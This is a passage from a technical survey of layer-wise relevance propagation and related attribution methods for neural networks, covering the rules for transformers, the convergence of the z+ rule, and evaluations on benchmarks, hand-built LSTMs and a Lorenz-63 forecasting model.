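Layer normalization computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations for each input, unlike batch normalization, which fixes them after training. RMSNorm, a simpler version, omits the mean and offset and divides by the root mean square of the activations. With either method, doubling all the activations leaves the output the same. Gradient×input scores add up to the rate at which the output changes as the activations are scaled up together, so here they add up to zero.

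For example, the activations $(1, 7)$ have a root mean square of 5, so RMSNorm turns them into $(0.2, 1.4)$. If the network's output is their sum, 1.6, gradient×input gives $(0.168, -0.168)$, which sums to zero instead of 1.6. In practice, the software adds a small constant $\delta$ to the variance $\sigma^2$ to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues show that, ignoring the scale and offset, a fraction $\delta / (\sigma^2 + \delta)$ of the relevance remains after propagation through LayerNorm. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, that fraction is about one millionth.

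Between the attention layers, a transformer has blocks of ordinary neurons, often called MLP blocks. In many language models, these blocks contain a gate, which multiplies two functions of the same input. If the factors are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but gradient×input assigns 12 to each factor, so the relevance adds up to 24, twice the correct total.

### Holding the multipliers constant

Ali and colleagues compute the attention weights and the spread $\sigma$ as usual, but treat them as constants in the backward pass. An attention head then becomes a linear layer with weights $p_{ij}$, and LRP-0 applies:

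$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{p_{ij} v_i}{\sum_{i'} p_{i'j} v_{i'}}\,R(y_j).$$

LayerNorm also becomes linear when its denominator is held constant, because subtracting the mean is a weighted sum. Later papers call this method conservative propagation. It needs one extra command per layer in the code, and then ordinary gradient×input. In the examples, the head's first token gets a relevance of 3 and RMSNorm's inputs get $(0.2, 1.4)$, so the relevances add up to the output in both cases.

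To test conservation, Ali and colleagues plotted the sum of the relevances against the output for two trained transformers, one that classified the sentiment of SST-2 film reviews and one that recognized handwritten digits. The new rules gave sums much closer to the output than gradient×input did, whose sums on the digits were almost anticorrelated with the output. Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining errors to the biases of the linear layers. The activation functions may also contribute. Arras, Puri and colleagues point out that this early version of the method had no LRP rule for those in the MLP blocks. It used their derivatives instead, which breaks conservation for functions such as GELU.

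Normalization seems to have been a larger problem than attention. Ali and colleagues added words to an empty text, most relevant first, and measured the average probability of the correct class. On SST-2 this was 0.847 with gradient×input, 0.855 with attention weights held constant, 0.907 with normalization held constant, and 0.908 with both held constant. In a test that removed the least relevant words, holding attention weights constant helped more, especially when normalization was also held constant.

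But treating a multiplier as constant leaves out whatever determined it. The query gets no relevance, so the explanation covers what a head attended to but not why. In the RMSNorm example, the second activation gets seven times the relevance of the first. Yet setting either to zero lowers the output from 1.6 to 1.41, because removing the larger activation also shrinks the divisor. In a layer with thousands of activations, a single one usually has less influence on the divisor.

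### Sending relevance through softmax and products

*AttnLRP* keeps the constant normalization but gives the attention weights a share. In each product $p_{ij} v_i$, half of the relevance goes to the weight and half to the value. Values are lists of numbers, so a weight collects its halves from all entries $k$ of the list:

$$R(p_{ij}) = \sum_k \frac{p_{ij} v_{ik}}{2\,y_{jk}}\,R(y_{jk}).$$

From the weights, relevance passes through softmax to the scores, and then half each to the query and the key. The softmax rule is a Taylor expansion at the actual scores:

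$$R(q_{ij}) = q_{ij}\Big(R(p_{ij}) - p_{ij} \sum_{i'} R(p_{i'j})\Big).$$

AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance. When all scores are zero, softmax still gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$. This acts like a bias, as does the sigmoid's output of 0.5 for an input of zero. AttnLRP assigns part of the relevance to this hidden bias and doesn't pass it on to the scores. In the example, the two attention weights receive a total relevance of 1.5, but only 0.41 reaches the scores.

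| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 3.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 4.65 |
| Constant attention weights | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.71 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.91 |
| Change in output without the token | 3 | −1 | – | – |

The second token lowers the output by taking a quarter of the attention. None of the rules shows this here, because the token's value and score are both zero.

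Earlier methods for transformers forced softmax to conserve relevance, either by spreading the hidden bias equally over the scores or by passing relevance straight through. Both can give relevance to a score of zero, and the next step down then divides by that score. In the AttnLRP paper's test of both treatments on the language model Llama 2, using a question about a passage on Mount Everest, relevances reached magnitudes of about $10^{15}$. With AttnLRP's rule or constant attention weights, they stayed between −4 and 4. Letting a bias keep its share of relevance is clearly better here, even though the remaining relevances no longer sum to the output.

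The paper presents its rules as deep Taylor decomposition, but the derivation is weak for normalization. It expands the division by $\sigma$ at zero, where the slope is $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, or 1,000 for $\delta = 10^{-6}$. If the actual spread is 1, the linear term is a thousand times too large, and a leftover constant must cancel nearly all of it. The derivation then adds that constant back to the same input, which gives the input all the relevance however bad the approximation was.

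In the paper's main test, the researchers replaced tokens in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. For Llama 2 predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, the area was 10.93 with AttnLRP, 7.85 with conservative propagation and 0.18 with gradient×input. For Mixtral, which uses another softmax to choose between blocks of neurons, the token ranked most relevant was within the correct answer to a question 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with conservative propagation.

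For an image transformer, the rule for the linear layers mattered far more than the rule for attention. Switching conservative propagation from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP with the γ-rule scored 6.19. The paper recommends skipping softmax in such models if speed is important.

AttnLRP can also run as gradient×input on a rewritten network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form to measure how strongly each input of a forecasting model drives its predictions. It averages the absolute relevances over many samples, which discards their signs, so the result depends little on exact conservation.

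### Leaving one word out

Removing a word and measuring the change in the output tests that word's effect directly but slowly. In a linear model without bias terms, LRP-0 gives the same numbers in a single backward pass. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely the two methods agree in BERT, a transformer trained for the study to classify film reviews. The researchers masked one token at a time and correlated the changes in the class score with the relevances. The perturbation score in the table is the area between two removal curves, as in the AttnLRP tests, and higher is better.

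| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Perturbation score, SST | Perturbation score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving one token out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

You et al. identify the softmax rule as a major source of the error, for two reasons. First, if all the scores are equal, the attention weights are a default that doesn't reflect evidence from the input, but relevance still flows through them. Second, removing a token is a large change, and the slope of softmax at the current scores may predict its effect badly. When they replaced AttnLRP's rule with constant attention weights in only some of BERT's twelve layers, the correlation improved most for the middle and later layers.

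However, the switch both removes the softmax rule and sends the full relevance to the values instead of half. The experiment can't separate these effects, so the softmax rule is a plausible but unproven cause of the difference. On IMDB, whose reviews are longer, the two methods hardly differ.

To study the products separately, You and colleagues built a small digit classifier with attention but no softmax. The attention's three factors can be grouped in either of two ways without changing the output. AttnLRP's scores for the two groupings had a correlation of only 0.79, because halving depends on how a product is grouped. Their correlations with the effects of leaving out single pixels were 0.07 and −0.07.

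Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. On IMDB, both LRP variants had about twice the perturbation score of leave-one-out. A long review often makes the same point several times, so removing any one word changes the output little, even if the words together determine it. Masking words can also produce texts unlike those the model saw in training. The low correlations show that users shouldn't read relevances in BERT as predictions of what would happen if a word were removed, but they don't show that the ranking of the words is wrong.

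### Relevance for parts of the model

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often want to know which component produced an answer. Activation patching tests this directly. It runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one component's activations from one run into the other, and measures the change in the output. Since each component needs its own run, attribution patching estimates the change from a gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, short for relevance patching, replace that gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

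$$\text{estimated change} = \sum_k \big(x_k^{\text{patch}} - x_k\big)\,\rho_k, \qquad R_k = x_k\,\rho_k.$$

Here $x_k$ are the component's original activations and $x_k^{\text{patch}}$ are those from the other prompt. RelP holds attention weights and normalization factors constant and uses the identity rule for activation functions. Gates follow the half-rule, which gives each factor half of the relevance, so each gets 6 in the example with a product of 12. Software can implement this by differentiating half of the product as usual and treating the other half as a constant.

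| Part of the network | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by $\sigma$ | constant divisor | constant divisor | constant divisor |
| Attention weights | constant | half of the relevance | constant |
| Activation function | derivative | identity rule | identity rule |
| Gate | no special rule | half to each factor | half to each factor |

These choices don't follow from one principle. The half-rule splits a gated product equally, for instance, while the identity rule gives SiLU's gate nothing.

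Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the estimates on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the model should answer "Anna". They used 100 pairs of prompts and eight models. For the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Gains were smaller for the outputs of attention heads, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest choosing the rules more carefully. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, RelP found groups of internal features that reproduced a small model's behavior about as well as the groups found by integrated gradients, which needed ten steps.

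This is good evidence for the rules, because the reference is an actual intervention in the model. But the sentences came from a few templates and the answers were single tokens, so results could differ for longer and freer text.

RelP also avoids most of the bias problem. It uses differences in a component's activations between two runs, so anything constant in those activations cancels, as it does in DeepLIFT. The estimated changes don't have to add up to the output, so RelP needs no rule for assigning the bias's share.

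### One rule per operation

Most LRP software needs new code for each architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works on the computation graph. This graph records every basic operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, and deep learning libraries build it to compute derivatives. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations and follows the graph backward from the output.

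The computation graph doesn't always store the numbers that LRP needs. The derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1, so the library can compute gradients without storing the terms. When DynamicLRP reaches such an addition, it creates a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the terms. It then computes the relevances it had postponed.

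For a sum $c = a + b$, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing the relevance by absolute size:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}\,R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|}\,R_c.$$

Splitting relevance in proportion to each term's absolute value avoids small denominators and conserves the total, but it gives positive relevance even to a term that lowers the sum. If a network adds its bias in a separate step, the rule would treat the bias the same way. For example, if the weighted inputs sum to 2 and the bias is −0.5, the bias would get a fifth of the neuron's relevance, with the same sign as the inputs' share.

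In 15 models for images, text and sound, the rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. This means that a rule exists, not that it is a good one. The comparisons with specialized software were favorable:

| Network | Measure | DynamicLRP | Specialized software |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | area between removal curves | 1.77 | 1.69 |
| VGG-16 | images per second | 21.8 | 29.4 |
| Image transformer | area between removal curves | 1.46 | 1.46 |
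| Image transformer | images per second | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Image transformer | peak memory | 1.6 GB | 0.96 GB |

The equal scores for the image transformer are expected because Lee and Millan Arias set their rules to imitate those AttnLRP recommends for such models, including skipping softmax. On questions about short texts, the most relevant token was within the correct answer 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large.

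### The offset in a normalization layer

LayerNorm contains two terms that could count as a bias: the learned offset $t_i$ and the subtracted mean $\mu$. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* compares ways to treat them in networks that detect vehicles from two sensors. It splits every activation into a part from each sensor and a bias part, and pushes the parts forward through the network with all multipliers held constant. For one sensor's part $h_i$, with mean $\bar h$, the options are:

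- The ratio rule subtracts the part's own mean, giving $a_i (h_i - \bar h)/\sigma$. Only the offset $t_i$ goes to the bias part.
- The identity rule gives $a_i h_i/\sigma$ and treats the mean of the full signal as a constant. The bias part gets $t_i - a_i\mu/\sigma$.
- The uniform rule divides $t_i - a_i\mu/\sigma$ equally among both sensors and the bias part.

The ratio rule treats the mean as Ali and colleagues do. In batch normalization the mean is a constant, so only the identity and uniform rules can be used.

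To compare the rules, the researchers replaced one sensor's data with an unrelated sample. That sensor's share of the prediction should then change completely, so the new share should correlate only weakly with the old one.

| Rule for batch norm | Rule for LayerNorm | Radar replaced | Camera replaced (with radar) | LiDAR replaced | Camera replaced (with LiDAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | identity | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
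| identity | uniform | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| identity | identity | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| identity | ratio | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Spreading batch normalization's constant equally was the worst choice for radar and LiDAR. A sensor's share of the constant stays the same whatever data the sensor delivers, so its old and new predictions look alike. The ratio rule was best or nearly best in every column, probably because it removes each sensor's average level. The experiment measures how well the sensors separate, not how well a heatmap ranks pixels or words, and these networks aren't language models. Even so, it supports tracking the offset separately and treating the mean as part of the signal.

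The bias part alone could detect some vehicles, much as the constants of image classifiers could recognize some images. According to the paper, the bias part also contains interactions left over from making the activation functions linear.

### What remains without biases in the linear layers

BERT and GPT-2 have biases in their linear layers and offsets in their normalization layers. Llama and Gemma dropped the biases from their linear layers. Qwen2 kept them only for queries, keys and values, and Qwen3 removed those too. Llama, Gemma and Qwen all use RMSNorm, which has no offset.

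In a transformer without bias terms, LRP-0 conserves relevance, apart from rounding and any ε, if the attention weights and normalization divisors are held constant and the identity rule and half-rule are used, because there are no biases to absorb relevance. The condition $b_j \leq 0$ also holds, since every bias is zero, but the guarantees of deep Taylor decomposition still don't apply because they also require ReLU neurons and non-negative activations.

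Softmax still adds a constant if relevance flows through it. This hidden bias of $1/N$ doesn't depend on any trained bias, and in the two-token example it absorbed most of the attention weights' relevance.

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs information about each token's position. BERT and GPT-2 add a list of numbers for each position to the token's own numbers. The list for position 5 is the same in every text, so it also acts like a bias. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) criticizes existing LRP methods for transformers for overlooking this information entirely and thereby violating conservation. Whether conservation fails depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues started from the numbers with the position already added, so their total includes the position's share, but a reader of the heatmap would credit that share to the word. Llama, Gemma and Qwen instead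 rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Position then affects only the attention scores, so it gets no relevance when the method treats attention weights as constant.

An input token can also act as a bias. Many language models place the same marker at the start of every text. In a model that processes text from left to right, this marker can't receive information from later tokens, so its activations in every layer are the same for all texts. Its contribution to later tokens is therefore a constant times an attention weight. In the Mount Everest example, conservative propagation put strong relevance on this marker, while AttnLRP gave the most to the token with the correct answer. Hiding the marker to get a cleaner heatmap removes part of the relevance sum, as if a bias had absorbed it.

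## How do the explanations fare in tests?

A trained network doesn't come with a correct heatmap to compare against, so researchers have to test explanations indirectly. One approach is to change something that ought to matter, such as the weights of the last layer or the class to be explained, and check whether the heatmap changes too. If it stays the same, it can't depend on that part of the computation, but a heatmap that changes may still be wrong, since random noise would also pass the test.

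Removal tests, which produced most of the scores for transformers, delete inputs in order of relevance. They measure whether a heatmap ranks the inputs correctly, but not whether the relevances have the right size. As with masked words, the altered images may also be unlike any in the training data. Retraining the network on the altered images avoids this, but the test then uses a different network from the one being explained. Sixt and colleagues point to a retraining benchmark in which integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a method that passes back only positive gradients, both did worse than a random ranking. Of the two, only guided backpropagation ignores the network's later layers, so a poor score on the benchmark doesn't show whether a method has this flaw.

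Researchers can also set up a task whose right answer they know, for example by drawing a box around the object or by building the network by hand. This tests directly whether the relevance is in the right place, provided the network uses the evidence its designers had in mind. If a classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them, a correct heatmap will get a bad score.

### Averages of averages

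Under the z⁺-rule, every neuron has a heatmap that shows where its relevance ends up. A neuron's heatmap is a weighted average of the heatmaps of the neurons below it, because the shares of relevance it passes to them are never negative and add up to one. In a deep network, this averaging is repeated at every layer, so the heatmaps of different output neurons tend to become alike.

The two-neuron example shows how fast this can happen. At $(2, 1)$, the z⁺-rule gives all of A's relevance to $x_1$ and splits B's relevance into 2/3 and 1/3. One can write these shares as the columns of a matrix, A's first and B's second. If three layers in a row used the same shares, the combined effect would be

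$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2/3 \\ 0 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 26/27 \\ 0 & 1/27 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All the relevance that starts at the top of A still ends up at the first input. For B, the share is now 96%, up from 67% after one layer, and it would be 99.6% after five. If A supported the class "cat" and B the class "dog", their heatmaps would be almost the same.

A matrix has rank one if its columns are all multiples of a single column. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one as the number of matrices grows, if the matrices themselves approach a limit that has no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when the corresponding neurons have no input in common. Neurons in convolutional layers often receive input from separate patches of the image, so their heatmaps become alike more slowly,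 and at first only within a neighborhood.

The theorem is about infinitely long products, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. To test whether 16 layers are enough, the researchers multiplied random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. When the entries were non-negative and half of them were zero, the columns of the product agreed up to rounding error after seven multiplications.

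The argument doesn't apply to LRP-0, because its shares can be negative. Under LRP-0, neuron A splits its relevance into 2 and −1, so the heatmap isn't an average. The argument also doesn't apply to DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues modified DeepLIFT to keep them separate, it converged as the theorem predicts.

Biases make little difference to whether heatmaps depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues treat them as weights, and the usual bias treatments for the z⁺-rule keep every share non-negative. Adding $\max(0, b_j)$ to the denominator shrinks a neuron's shares but leaves their proportions unchanged. A network that satisfies the condition $b_j \leq 0$ can therefore still produce heatmaps that don't depend on the class.

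### What happens when the last layers change?

Sixt and colleagues tested a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 200 images for each network. They first compared the heatmap for the true class with that for a random class, using a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the z⁺-rule and other methods that converge, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the remaining methods. For one photograph, the z⁺-rule gave nearly the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

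Next, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down. The methods fell into the same two groups. In one group, the heatmaps hardly changed even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers, at which point the network's output was meaningless. (Random weights can make the explained score negative, which reverses the sign of the whole z⁺ heatmap. The researchers allowed for this by also comparing the inverted heatmap.)

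Finally, they started the backward pass from two random sets of relevances and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 if the results point in the same direction. Every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, though the αβ-rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less on VGG-16 and gave noisier heatmaps. The common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 converged despite its negative relevances. Even in the network with six layers, the median similarity for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999.

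*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a different explanation for this insensitivity, tracing it to an alignment between the input and the attributions that builds up from layer to layer. On this account, changing the weights changes the heatmap if it destroys the alignment. The paper also discusses an earlier finding that many of the methods that fail randomization tests do well in removal tests. The two results are compatible, at least for pictures with a single object. A heatmap that marks the object regardless of the class being explained will still rank the pixels well, and removal tests don't check whether the heatmap would change for another class.

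### The right object for the wrong answer

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a test in which several objects could receive relevance. It uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple shapes on a plain gray surface, with questions such as what color the small metal sphere is. The correct pixels can be marked exactly because the background carries no information and the question determines which objects matter. The benchmark has 10,000 images, with 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that are more complex.

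The heatmaps explain a relation network, which first processes the image and then compares pairs of locations. One score is the fraction of relevance that falls on the correct objects. The other selects the top-ranked pixels, as many as the objects contain, and counts how many lie on the objects. Neither score requires changing the image or the network.

The z⁺-rule did particularly well. Sixt and Landgraf quote the 2022 journal version, which found "a high connection between the relevance heatmaps and the target objects" and suggested that convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers. This seemed to contradict the earlier results, so they repeated the experiment. Their relation network answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.3% for the original. They then compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same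 type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with heatmaps for a different question.

The z⁺-rule highlighted other objects when the question changed, but its heatmap did not visibly change when the answer changed. Most pixels changed little in either comparison, but about ten times as many went from one end of the scale to the other when the question changed as when the answer did.

Both findings hold because the question and the answer enter the calculation at different points. The image layers produce an 8×8 grid of locations. The network forms all 4,096 pairs of locations and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair, so the question influences the activations immediately after the image layers. The activations determine how relevance is divided, and locations that match the question receive more relevance because they are more active. A new question therefore changes the matrices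 used in the backward pass. The answer to be explained changes only the vector that the backward pass starts from, and a matrix product close to rank one turns every starting vector into nearly the same heatmap. This reasoning applies whether or not the network has biases.

The answers "sphere" and "cube" get the same heatmap. It makes sense for both heatmaps to mark the same object, because the evidence for either answer is in the same pixels. But those pixels count for one answer and against the other, and a rule that allows only positive relevance can't show the difference. Sixt and Landgraf add that if someone altered the network to predict spheres instead of cubes, the explanation would not reflect the change.

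Arras and colleagues also argue that ordinary image classifiers should produce similar heatmaps for different classes, because they detect all important features in the same way for every class and only weigh them differently in the last layer. This explains some of the similarity, but not why LRP-0 and DeepLIFT give clearly different heatmaps for different classes in the same networks, although part of that difference may be noise.

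I think the benchmark is good evidence that the z⁺-rule finds the part of a scene that a network uses, but it is no evidence that the rule explains why the network gave one answer instead of another.

### Mixing rules and subtracting classes

LRP's developers knew about the problem before there was a theorem about it. Montavon, Samek and Müller had recommended using few fully connected layers, so that relevance would stay connected to the predicted concept. By 2019, many users were mixing rules across layers, and Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, measured whether this helped. They used LRP-0 or the ε-rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. In some versions, the lowest layer used a flat rule, which gives all inputs of a neuron the same share.

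They measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside a box around the object. They tested CaffeNet on Pascal VOC photographs, which often show several classes, and VGG-16 on ImageNet, which has one labeled class per picture. The weighted score divides this share by the box's share of the image area, so the uniform heatmap scores 1. An object counts as small if its box covers at most a quarter of the image. The mixtures in the table include the flat rule.

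| Rule | Weighted score, Pascal VOC | Weighted score, ImageNet | Share in box, small ImageNet objects | Share in box, all ImageNet objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with α = 2, β = 1 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 39.7% | 71.4% |
| Mixture with α = 1, β = 0 | 2.60 | 1.70 | 34.7% | 69.0% |
| α = 1, β = 0 in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 | 30.6% | 69.9% |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.13 | 1.35 | 23.6% | 63.2% |
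| Uniform heatmap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.8% | 54.7% |

Mixing helped most on Pascal VOC, where a rule that marks every object puts relevance on the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the mixture with α = 1 was better for small objects but slightly worse overall than using α = 1 everywhere. This pattern would be expected if mixing helps mainly by separating classes. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did, so both networks relied mainly on the object, an assumption the test depends on.

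Both networks have biases, but Kohlbrenner and colleagues write the denominators of their rules without bias terms and don't say how the software handled them. They used a different software package for each network, so the two packages may have treated the biases differently.

Sixt and colleagues found that the same kind of mixture helps only partly. In VGG-16, relevance from the fully connected layers can brighten or darken whole areas of the heatmap, but the details within each area stay the same. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to scaling a fixed picture on a coarse grid. Finding an object's box requires little more than that, so the good localization scores don't contradict the criticism. In ResNet-50, the mixture left the whole heatmap insensitive, because average-pooling sends the same relevance pattern to every location and the next layers down mix locations across a grid of only 7×7.

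*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) introduced another remedy, contrastive LRP, after finding that plain LRP didn't distinguish classes well. The method computes one heatmap for the chosen class and a second for its opposite, for instance all other classes together. It scales both to the same total, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps only the positive values.

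In the three-layer example, the heatmaps were $(0.963, 0.037)$ for "dog" and $(1, 0)$ for "cat". The contrastive heatmap for "dog" is $(0, 0.037)$. Rescaling it for display puts all the visible relevance on the second input. This shows how the two classes differ, but 96% of the relevance is lost, and the rest no longer adds up to the score.

*Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), which also presents the method as its own, reports that the method gave better explanations than LRP, both by eye and by measurement. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) constructs a case in which the method fails because two other classes depend on the same hidden neuron as the chosen class. Their penalties reduce that neuron's relevance to zero, and the relevance ends up at the wrong input. Sixt and colleagues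 object that subtraction does not remove the convergence, so the method has to work with whatever small difference remains.

### Networks built by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) chose every network weight by hand to avoid uncertainty about what a network has learned. The LSTMs read strings of symbols and solve their tasks perfectly. Hao applied LRP using the ε-rule with ε = 0.001, assigning no relevance to the LSTM's gates and leaving the biases' share of the relevance with the biases.

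The simplest network determines whether a string contains more a's than b's. It adds a fixed amount to a counter for every a and subtracts the same amount for every b, so every symbol should get relevance of about the same size, positive for a and negative for b. Gradient×input and integrated gradients assign relevance this way. LRP fails whenever the counter returns to zero partway through the string. For "aabbb", it assigns relevance only to the last b, although all five symbols changed the counter by the same amount.

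The cause is numerical. Relevance passes back to the earlier symbols through the counter, in proportion to the counter's value, so none reaches them if that value is zero. If the value is tiny but not zero, LRP-0 would recover the relevance by dividing by the same value in the next step, but ε prevents this. Hao varied how exactly the counter returned to zero and tested 1,000 strings each time. The fraction with blank beginnings rose from 0.2% to 99.8% as the return became more exact.

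This network also shows how LRP handles a bias term. Its score for "no" is a constant that comes from a bias, so no symbol can affect it, and LRP correctly gives every symbol a relevance of zero. Spreading the bias equally among the hidden neurons would have given them relevance for this constant, and some of it might have reached the symbols. Leaving the bias out of the denominator would have caused a division by zero.

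A second task is to detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an a followed at some point by a b. Hao solved it with two networks. One keeps counters, and the other simulates a machine that moves between states and overwrites its memory at every step. To compare the methods, Hao repeatedly removed the most relevant symbol from each of 100 strings until no pair was left. Removing a symbol always leaves a valid string, so this test avoids unnatural inputs. The table shows the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better.

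| Method | Network with counters | Network with states |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Removing each symbol in turn | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient×input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradients | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

For the network with counters, LRP did about as well as gradient×input, but it assigned no relevance to the first letter of a pair, because that letter doesn't raise the counters that determine the output. For the network with states, it marked only the last symbol and was no better than chance. Both networks give the same answers, so how well LRP works depends on how a network computes its answer, which is normally unknown.

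LRP was the only method that gave sensible results on the task of predicting the next closing bracket, where it correctly marked the bracket that needed closing. The network's tanh neurons operate far into the flat part of the curve, where all gradients are zero but the ratio of output to input is not.

These networks are extreme cases, with gates almost completely open or shut and counters that return to exactly zero. Trained networks are probably less extreme, so the failures may be rarer in practice.

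### A system with known equations

In the Lorenz-63 study of August 2026, Higgs and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU neurons to predict the state of the system 25 time steps ahead. The forecasts were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. Because the system's physical equations are known, one can compute, without using the network, how the true future state depends on each variable, and test the explanations against the result.

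From this, they built a separate reference for each family of methods. They compared plain gradients with the true derivatives, gradient×input and LRP with the true derivatives multiplied by the state, and integrated gradients and Shapley values with the true derivatives averaged along a path from a baseline. They tested three versions of LRP. The first used the ε-rule with ε = 0.1 in every layer. The other two replaced it in the second-to-last layer, one with the γ-rule and the other with the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

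Each family agreed best with its own reference. Except for the αβ-rule, the sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference. The correlation with another family's reference was only 0.19 to 0.33. The signs were less informative, since they agreed with the matching reference in 90% to 100% of cases and with the wrong one in 65% to 76%.

Although only one layer used the αβ-rule, its scores had a correlation of only 0.68 with gradient×input, compared with 0.95 for the ε- and γ-rules. Higgs and colleagues advise against the αβ-rule when the sign of an influence matters, because it discards whatever pushes the forecast down. The reference for LRP is gradient×input with the true derivatives, so a rule designed to differ from gradient×input is bound to score worse. The test therefore measures how far the αβ-rule departs from that formula without establishing that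 the formula is the right explanation.

For six of the seven methods, the scores matched the physics worst in the stable parts of the system, where the network forecasts best. Small errors hardly grow there, so a network can predict well even if its derivatives are wrong. In such cases, a heatmap that doesn't match the physics may still describe the network correctly, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the explanation is bad.

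Higgs and colleagues don't say whether their network had biases. It probably did, since they used PyTorch, which adds them by default. The formulas start the sum in the denominator at index 0, the usual notation for treating the bias as an extra neuron.

### A missing comparison

None of these results comes from changing only the treatment of the bias while keeping the network and the rule fixed. The closest is the comparison of normalization rules in networks with two sensors, but it didn't test whether the heatmaps were right. Grabska-Barwińska's comparison of ResNet-50 with and without biases changed the network.

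Hand-built networks would make such a test easy. One could build a network with several outputs that depend on the inputs in known ways, add positive and negative biases, and score the same rule with the bias treated as an extra neuron, left out, or spread over the inputs. Hao's constant "no" score is one such case, and only treating the bias as an extra neuron clearly gives the right answer there.
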